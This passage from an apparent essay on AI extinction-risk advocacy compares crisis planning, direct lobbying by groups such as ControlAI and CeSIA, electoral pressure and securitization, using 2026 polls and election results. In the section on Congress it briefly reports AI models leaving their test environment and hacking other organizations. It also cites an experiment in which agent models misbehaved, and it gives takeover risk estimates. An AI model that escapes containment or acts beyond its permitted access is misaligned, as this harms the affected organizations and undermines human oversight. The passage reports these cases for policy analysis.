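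The authority could then compare the plans. It might find, for example, that an AI company expects cloud providers to cut off a rogue model, while the cloud providers intend to wait for a government order. Organizations that filed good plans might get easier access to public contracts. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan occurred.

Mengesha expects resistance, because each organization would pay for its own preparation while the benefits went to everyone. Companies also resist limits on their options, and publishing a trigger would impose some. Olson described the same problems, and they apply before a crisis, when the registry would have to start. A government could probably set up a voluntary registry fairly easily, but the bonds would need the kind of political support that the crisis was supposed to provide.

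A plan also helps only if the officials in charge use it. Before the invasion of Iraq, the State Department organized a large project in which Iraqi exiles and other experts planned for the country's future. The Pentagon, which ran the occupation, mostly ignored it. An advocate with a good plan for an AI crisis should therefore find out which officials would be in charge, and get them to read the plan and test it in an exercise beforehand.

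Some of this work conflicts with public campaigning. One reader of Elmore's essay suggested that people who expect a crisis should hold some proposals in reserve and avoid statements that would cost them credibility now. Elmore agreed, but replied that part of the movement still has to do the slow work of persuading people, or nobody will interpret the event correctly. Different organizations could do the two jobs, with campaigners explaining the danger in public while policy specialists draft proposals and get to know officials.

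## The case for persuading decision makers directly

Some advocates see no need to wait for a crisis. They think most politicians have done nothing about extinction risk from AI because nobody has explained it to them, and that a frank conversation would change many minds. If they are right, advocates should spend much more of their time meeting decision makers.

### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), started emailing British lawmakers in December 2024 without a single contact in Parliament. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to brief everyone with a role in making law, talk openly about extinction, and ask each person to take a public position. ControlAI divides the work into four steps:

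1. Attention: getting a meeting, usually with a cold email.
2. Information: explaining what AI companies are trying to build and how it could end in extinction.
3. Persuasion: getting the politician to care.
4. Action: asking for something that this particular politician can do.

At first, ControlAI worked mostly on getting politicians' attention and informing them. It regards persuasion as the easiest step, because politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. Getting them to act takes more work, since a single backbencher has little power and each one needs a different request.

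In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) explains that the plan starts with awareness because countries won't take on the burdens of preventing superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger. Prevention would require national bans and an international agreement, enforced by inspections and sanctions like those against nuclear proliferation.

The LessWrong essay on Friedman's model also reports that meetings with policymakers are easy to get and that many policymakers seem to agree. It concludes that they are waiting for a crisis, whereas ControlAI thinks most of them have never had such a meeting.

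### A thousand influential people

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, proposes persuading a narrower group. This group is the 100 or so people who set the direction of AI policy worldwide, and about 1,000 people around them, such as ministers' advisers, legislative staff and leading journalists. The author reasons that advocates can rarely reach a president, and that a president's views are roughly the average of the advisers' views anyway. The officials who enforce a law also have to take the danger seriously, or companies can ignore the law.

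The essay describes a funnel that each of these people has to move through.

| Level | The policymaker's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | Actively pushes for measures against it |
| 3 | Keeps pushing even when it is costly or lonely |

The author estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 decision makers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is one advocate's impression, and the author discloses a conflict of interest from running a think tank that tries to persuade decision makers directly.

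The essay's case for moving effort out of research is that governments and companies aren't using what researchers have already worked out. For example, governments still don't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, even though the US government's AI Action Plan mentions the idea. The essay also cites rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world continues much as it is now and about 19 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt earlier put the risk under such an agreement at 7 percent, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain even to someone who believes in it.

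The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group with an obvious interest in the result, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The essay argues for equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the group shut down for lack of funding, which is consistent with its complaint that there are too few advocates.

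Companies have more people doing this work. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

### Do politicians fear for their own lives?

ControlAI is confident that politicians are easy to persuade because it expects them to see AI as a threat to themselves. Some advocates use the same self-preservation argument against waiting for a disaster. They add that concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, without a catastrophe.

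Suppose a legislator in her forties believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. That is more than her chance of dying from all other causes combined over the same period. But her single vote hardly changes the risk, so, as in Olson's free-rider problem, self-interest gives her little reason to spend political capital on it. A president or prime minister can affect the risk far more and so has a much stronger selfish reason to act, which supports trying to persuade the most senior leaders.

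The bigger difficulty is making people feel a 10 percent risk. Skeptics of the self-preservation argument doubt that abstract predictions can do this, much as Wiener would. Many people keep smoking even though they know that cigarettes kill. One suggested remedy is to make the danger vivid with realistic scenarios in print, film or video games.

### What policymakers say about persuasion

Nathan and Hyams offer some evidence from interviewees who were not campaigning for this strategy. The interviewees thought individuals could make a difference, especially early on. One, with experience at the United Nations, said it is rarely possible to change much once political positions have "crystallised."

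Another interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take one catastrophic risk more seriously. He helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which committed a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the issue. He said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues." This case supports CeSIA's emphasis on advisers, though it also shows that advocates can sometimes get a policy adopted without convincing the politician.

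The interviewees disagreed about how openly to talk about global catastrophic risk. One thought that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" because it sounds more like existing policy. Another hoped that within three to five years people could say "global catastrophic risk" to a four-star general without coming across as "a doomsday prepper."

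They also described obstacles that a good briefing can't remove. A UN health security expert pointed out that governments put their own citizens first in an emergency, whatever agreements they have signed. Nathan and Hyams list economic and strategic competition as obstacles, and found no corresponding opportunities for reform at that level. They compare this to climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science and still don't act decisively. If AI follows the same pattern, informing officials about the risks won't be enough.

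Persuasion can also target people outside government. Some interviewees thought that companies, development banks, insurers and sovereign wealth funds made the real decisions. The CeSIA essay suggests persuading employees of AI companies, who can press their chief executives to speak more frankly to the heads of state they meet.

### Results in Britain

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* is the most detailed evaluation of ControlAI. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

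By May 5, 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. About three staff members did the work. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting, 48.5 percent later signed. The rate among all lawmakers would probably be lower, because those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

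The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed, depending on which lawmakers are counted. The table shows annual rates calculated from the evaluation's figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Staff working on Parliament | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
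| ControlAI | A statement on superintelligence | About 3 | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 1 to 2 | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 3 to 5 | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a climate change law | 10 to 20 | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers twice as fast as Zero Hour, the campaign that the evaluation considers most similar to it, but recruited members of the House of Commons at the same rate. Matching Zero Hour there is impressive because ControlAI's subject was much less familiar. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and more than 60 percent of the public wanted a European referendum before the People's Pledge began campaigning for one. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction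 risk.

### What a signature is worth

The statement's wording makes it easier to sign than its supporters sometimes suggest. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees with them. It then warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign just to support a promise the party had already made.

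One critic counted 35 MPs, about 5 percent of the Commons, among the first 112 supporters. The critic then looked up what five of the signers had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on unrelated issues such as deepfakes and data centers.

ControlAI replies that signatures are meant to lead to harder steps, and some have. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

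On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. A ban is a much stronger demand than the original statement, so their request is better evidence of conviction than the 125 signatures.

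The government refused to support Sobel's bill. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was also exploring narrower measures against national security risks. If the government adopts some of these, the campaign may have helped even though its bill failed.

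In Tsebelis's terms, ControlAI has mostly recruited people without a veto. Ministers decide what the British government will support. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can press ministers, and ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, but convincing one minister would probably matter more than getting another hundred signatures.

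The method has worked elsewhere with very few people. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held hearings on the risks of superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices.

### How far Congress has moved

By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress, split almost evenly between the parties, had publicly discussed losing control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives this figure and places about three members at level 3 of its funnel.

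The essay adds that the total started from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles about every 5.5 months. But growing from five members to 40 in about 40 months means doubling every 13 months, so the faster rate can only describe recent growth. A majority of Congress would have discussed the subject in about 15 months at the faster rate, or in three years at the slower one.

*What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. It found no clear partisan divide, and few members of either party had said much about it. The study used one language model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and it warns that the results are subjective and noisy.

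Some members of Congress do sound alarmed. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at one hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now," and Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many colleagues. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call from a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

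Advocates can't take all the credit for this. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) links that month's proposals in Congress to recent cyber incidents that raised fears of developers losing control of their models. The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter requesting hearings because Anthropic's models had left their test environment and hacked other organizations on three occasions. In Britain, Sobel also cited "an early warning shot" when calling for action. ControlAI had gathered its 125 supporters by early May, so the September proposals cannot explain that success. But briefings and events probably both contributed to the later shift from statements to bills.

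CeSIA's head had a similar experience with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments earlier in 2026. The essay concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than all the civil society groups combined. But the ministers' staff the author met worried only about hacking, and some asked whether it was all hype.

### What international officials hear

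CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

A search for exact words can miss submissions that describe a danger without using the expected term. A reader of the essay had a language model check every submission and found that 108, or 7 percent, raised concerns such as losing control of AI. The author then reread the 64 submissions that CeSIA's tool had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or something equally severe. Loss of control is therefore a minority concern in these submissions, and mentions of extinction are very rare.

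The submissions came largely from organizations trying to influence officials, so they are better evidence of what officials hear than of what they believe. They still support the claim that few people are arguing about existential risk. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines," or firm limits on AI, which suggests that advocates may find allies for strict rules among people who never mention extinction.

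### Why one meeting may not be enough

The essay's evidence suggests that changing minds is hard. It cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which volunteers hold long, personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. A ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd.

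That seems to contradict ControlAI's 48.5 percent, but a signature doesn't measure attitude. Voters also usually have a settled view on the contested issues that canvassers raise, whereas many lawmakers had never thought about superintelligence. Information should have more effect on people who don't yet have an opinion, so this advantage will shrink as AI becomes a familiar political dispute.

The essay concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent people. If five conversations each added 0.08 standard deviations and none of the effect faded, they would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. The author therefore asks funders to stop treating one group's work with an institution as a reason to reject other advocacy groups. In the author's experience, an institution can be considered "covered" because somebody gave one talk there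 in 2023.

### Officials who have heard the case and rejected it

More meetings will do little to persuade people who have already considered the argument and disagree. Lieu, the early signer, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. He told Politico that fear was no basis for a law, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop." Jay Obernolte, the task force's chair, had talked for months with IBM and its allies, and said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were that dangerous. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes both men.

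Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, observed something similar after an international AI summit in Delhi. He found that talking about very powerful AI can seem impolite in global policy circles, because people see "AGI" as an American imperial project. The CeSIA essay argues that distrust of the messenger is a reason to send advocates who are independent of American companies. Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi with the help of a report.

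Lieu's objection needs a different answer, because he had accepted that there might be something to fear and was asking for a mechanism. Research helps advocates persuade people in this case. The CeSIA author uses the same paper in every presentation to policymakers, on an experiment in which AI models misbehaved while acting as agents, because it gives policymakers something concrete to look at. If advocates stop funding such experiments, they may soon run out of examples to show skeptical legislators.

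### Candor and access

Advocates who speak openly about extinction can also lose future meetings. CeSIA removed the page on AI risks from its website because someone argued that CeSIA would look more institutional without it, a decision the author now regrets. About ten organizations once invited CeSIA to co-sign a submission to an international consultation. Most had publicly backed red lines for AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, declined, and sent its own version.

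The author accepts that international institutions limit how far openly campaigning groups can get, and suggests that some organizations work inside the institutions while others speak bluntly from outside. ControlAI's experience shows that blunt groups can meet backbenchers. The group barely appears in ministers' diaries, which might mean that speaking bluntly keeps groups from meeting ministers, or just that ControlAI was small and new and had concentrated on Parliament.

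A reader with experience in Washington proposed starting with a danger that politicians already believe in. The reader had never seen anyone convince a political operative by talking about AI escaping human control, but had convinced someone with the prospect of terrorists using AI to make a virus. This approach works for requests such as better testing of powerful models, which would help against both dangers. It is less suited to seeking a ban on superintelligence, because an official worried only about terrorists could reasonably prefer to restrict access to the models.

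### Awareness can feed a race

A politician who comes to believe in superintelligence may want to build it first. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie as members who take AGI seriously, but the only danger they discuss is losing a race to China. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction." Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI security, warned at the same event that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns, according to an article published by Rep. Min's office.

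The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposal, because alarmed people then join the race to build AI and found new companies, as happened with OpenAI. The usual reply is that advocates now have plenty of proposals. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, for example, mentions a full draft bill that the group has presented to the prime minister's office. Having a draft ready does not address Ball's separate worry that hasty laws will lock in bad rules. Someone who puts the risk of takeover near 50 percent will accept some bad rules to reduce it, while someone who puts it near 1 percent may not.

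A proposal also won't prevent a race if the politician misunderstands the danger. A politician who thinks a superintelligence would obey whoever built it has a strong reason to build it before China does, but that reason disappears if they think nobody could control it. Tokuda asked at the hearing whether Congress should also worry about China or Russia losing control of their own systems, a question that makes sense only to someone who understands that a superintelligence might be uncontrollable. An advocate with half an hour in a legislator's office should probably spend most of it explaining that possibility.

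## The case for electoral pressure and mass movements

Politicians who understand a danger may still fail to act if voters don't punish them for it. Kuperman (2026) therefore wants advocates to spend less time persuading politicians and more time replacing them. The essay, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, was published on LessWrong in April 2026 in response to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for strict, globally enforced limits on AI development. Kuperman asks how such a law could pass without a political movement behind it.

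ControlAI expects politicians to act because they want to stay alive. Kuperman doubts this, because even top researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and politicians know far less about it and hear more from AI companies.

### Popular measures that stall

Kuperman's main claim is that Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws on issues that don't threaten its members' reelection. The essay's three examples support this claim to different degrees.

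Marijuana legalization is the best example of electoral pressure changing policy. Most Americans have supported it since 2013. Marijuana is still illegal under federal law because Congress has not acted, but about half the states have legalized recreational use, many through ballot measures that let voters bypass the legislature.

Since 1999, more Americans have favored ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, but Congress has kept it. Some seats depended on the issue. Florida was a swing state for decades, and many Cuban American voters there cared intensely about keeping the embargo. Politicians were responding to electoral pressure from this small group, so the case is better evidence for the influence of voters with intense views than for policy inertia.

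Asbestos is the weakest example, because Kuperman concedes that there is little polling on it. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2016, in a law that the chemical industry also supported, and the agency banned the main remaining type in 2024. The court acted as a veto point, which explains much of the delay. Kuperman adds that many Americans think asbestos is already banned, which would explain why few of them demanded a ban.

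Kuperman also chose only cases in which policy stalled. The 2016 chemicals law suggests that Congress sometimes acts without much electoral pressure. Kuperman's cases support the more modest claim that popularity alone is often not enough to change policy. So does the failed attempt to repeal the telephone tax, described in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues.

The essay ends by promoting a presidential campaign for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work. One reader objected that a 10 percent chance of persuading a mainstream president is better than a 1 percent chance of electing an ally. Kuperman replied that advocates can try both, and that politicians won't care until they see that voters do. If the campaign had a 1 percent chance of winning and raised the chance of persuading any other winner from 10 to 12 percent, the total chance of success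 would rise to about 13 percent. Most of that gain would come from the campaign's influence on the winner if Moskovitz lost. A humiliating defeat could instead lower the chance of persuading the winner, by showing politicians that the issue wins few votes.

### From concern to a vote in Congress

Electoral pressure works in four steps:

1. Concern: people think that something is a problem.
2. Salience: it is on their minds more than most other issues.
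3. Votes and donations: they choose candidates, give money or volunteer because of it.
4. Legislators' behavior: politicians notice, and change their positions to keep their seats.

Most people who think AI is developing too fast would not change their vote over it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 64 percent of them, or 192,000, hold that view, but only 2 percent of voters, or 6,000, would switch candidates because of it. If 5,000 switch to the candidate who wants stricter rules and 1,000 switch the other way, the gap between the candidates changes by 8,000 votes. That could decide a close race, but it would make no difference to a legislator who usually wins by 60,000. In a safe seat, campaigners would do better in the party primary, where fewer people vote.

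Legislators also react to races other than their own. If one loses a seat over AI, others may change position without waiting for their own voters to complain.

### Where extinction drops out

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly.

The issue ranks much lower when voters compare it with others. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named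 the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

Extinction is only one of the reasons people worry about AI, and it seems to be poor at motivating them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which were most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

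| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also very effective, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Weak overall, but did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Weak overall, mostly because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score, and worst or second worst in most groups |

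Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Search data fit the last explanation. Few Americans searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The test forced people to rank the messages, so existential risk could come last even if it moved many of them. It also measured what people found compelling, without checking whether they then signed petitions or made calls. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem to politics. Jobs, the leading theme, may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests. Opinion may also have changed since the AI incidents of 2026.

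### Nearer harms or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the public pressure to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* illustrates why they might be right. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though the city has a long history of protest.

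Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy calls these problems symptoms of a disease, which is the unchecked power of AI investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, also favors taking "side roads to get to the destination."

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular AI safety movement at all. Leicht thinks that a movement trying to address everyone's worries will stop campaigning on extinction risk, and that the demands that rally a crowd often make poor policy. In Leicht's view, AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and vague public support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both.

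Leicht objects to issue bundling, which means campaigning on several issues together. Bundling adds supporters, but they want different things. Suppose a coalition has 100 activists, of whom 60 care most about jobs, 35 about children and five about extinction. A legislature could satisfy 95 of them by funding retraining and setting age limits for chatbots. The remaining five would have spent years helping to pass laws that hardly affect extinction risk.

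Naming extinction avoids this problem, since legislators can't claim to have dealt with a danger their law doesn't address. It also tells people what the campaigners actually believe. But it keeps the movement small, and Transformer points out that extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so the movement may need allies to get extinction onto the agenda.

Alarming people may also lead some to violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack. One case can't show that talk of extinction causes violence. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might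 expect.

### Agreeing on the law but not the reason

Groups with different worries can support the same measure. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement" between people who focus on AI's present harms and people who focus on its long-term dangers. The term comes from constitutional law and describes an agreement on what to do between people who disagree about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. Such an agreement is useful when a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

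Stix and Maas use three precedents to argue that a community has more influence when it cooperates. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. From the 1950s, scientists opposed to missile defenses largely agreed on concrete goals, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The two successes involved fairly small groups of experts. Parents, unions and people living near data centers would find it harder to keep to a common position.

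The approach also depends on finding a measure that serves everyone. Age limits on chatbots would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Mandatory outside testing could protect children and also catch models that help people build weapons or that resist human control, if the law requires tests for all of these. A national ban on superintelligence would be a difficult basis for such an agreement, because it makes little sense to people who think superintelligence is science fiction.

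### What money bought in the 2026 elections

AI became a major subject of campaign spending in the 2026 US midterms. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The $79 million is far below the billions that Kuperman expected from opponents of regulation alone.

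Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC network $1 million.

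The table shows some of the contests where the networks spent most visibly. The figures for Colorado and Alabama come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
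| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
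| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and the side favoring safeguards outspent its opponents almost two to one in that race. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against it.

After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto industry's main super PAC network used the same tactic. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved.

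It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from the general swing against Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline," which suggests that candidates could now be attacked for having the industry's support. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, including some backed by the safeguards side.

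Voters were much clearer when they could vote on data centers directly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These results show that anger about AI can influence how people vote. They are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because a data center also affects its neighbors' electricity bills, water and scenery. Companies can build elsewhere after a local refusal, although enough refusals would slow AI development.

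### The nuclear freeze

The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s warned openly of catastrophe and still drew mass support. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York. That year voters approved freeze measures in nine states and rejected one only in Arizona. Polls often found that more than 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze.

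The movement then struggled with the later steps of the mechanism. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate voted down a freeze that October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people who wanted a freeze must have voted for Reagan because of other issues. The two governments never adopted the freeze.

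Supporters credit the movement with indirect successes. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war, and in 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Congress also limited deployment of the new MX missile to half the number Reagan wanted. But Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons probably contributed a lot to the treaty, and historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. In March 1983, Reagan also offered the public a missile defense program as a different answer to the danger, but critics expected it to speed up the arms race.

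AI campaigners would find it harder to build such a movement because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film affected people because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

A movement that fails to pass its proposal can still help later by being ready for a crisis. European campaigners had been organizing against genetically modified food since the 1980s, which helped them take advantage of events in 1997 and 1998. An organized movement might solve part of Elmore's problem with warning shots, because its members would already know what an alarming event meant and what to demand.

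### Polarization, money and the wrong laws

A movement that depends on elections could turn AI safety into one party's cause. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports scores for every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). On data centers, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. AI-skeptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, which could widen the gap. A movement backed only by Democrats would struggle to pass laws even if Democrats controlled Congress, because a Republican president can veto bills.

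Supporters of electoral pressure can reply that the parties' voters are closer together than this suggests. Majorities of both say AI is developing too fast, and Rouhandeh found that legislators' records on AI issues other than data centers were mixed across party lines. Campaigners could also tailor their messages to different voters, for example by warning Trump supporters about AI-assisted weapons. Tailoring messages will be harder if data centers remain the most visible part of the issue.

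Opponents of regulation will usually have more money, for the reasons Olson and Wilson gave. The 2026 results are encouraging because the industry's preferred candidate in South Carolina lost despite heavy spending. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the safeguards side's spending often failed too, and election results don't show how many legislators held back a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign, and companies can keep lobbying between elections.

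Finally, public anger could produce laws aimed at the wrong harm. Legislators could even use a popular cause to pass a law that makes extinction more likely, such as by combining child safety rules with a clause that cancels stricter state laws on the most powerful models. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organized will shape the result. Advocates worried about extinction would need to write their own clause early and get their allies to commit to it. A sponsor who removed that clause but kept the protections for children would test the alliance, because parents' groups would then have to decide whether to oppose a bill that gave them everything they had asked for.

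## The case for treating existential risk as a security threat

In elections, the risk of human extinction usually gets less attention than prices and health care. But governments handle a few dangers outside ordinary politics. When leaders accept that their country's survival is at stake, they can spend enormous sums, work in secret, and override objections that would normally stop them. Some scholars want governments to treat threats to humanity with the same urgency. Others fear that governments would respond by arming against each other.

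### How an issue becomes a security threat

The political scientist Ole Wæver developed securitization theory in the late 1980s to explain how issues come to be treated as threats to survival. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, describes its main elements, which fit together in four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a president, names a threat.
2. The speaker claims that it endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state.
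3. The speaker calls for extraordinary measures.
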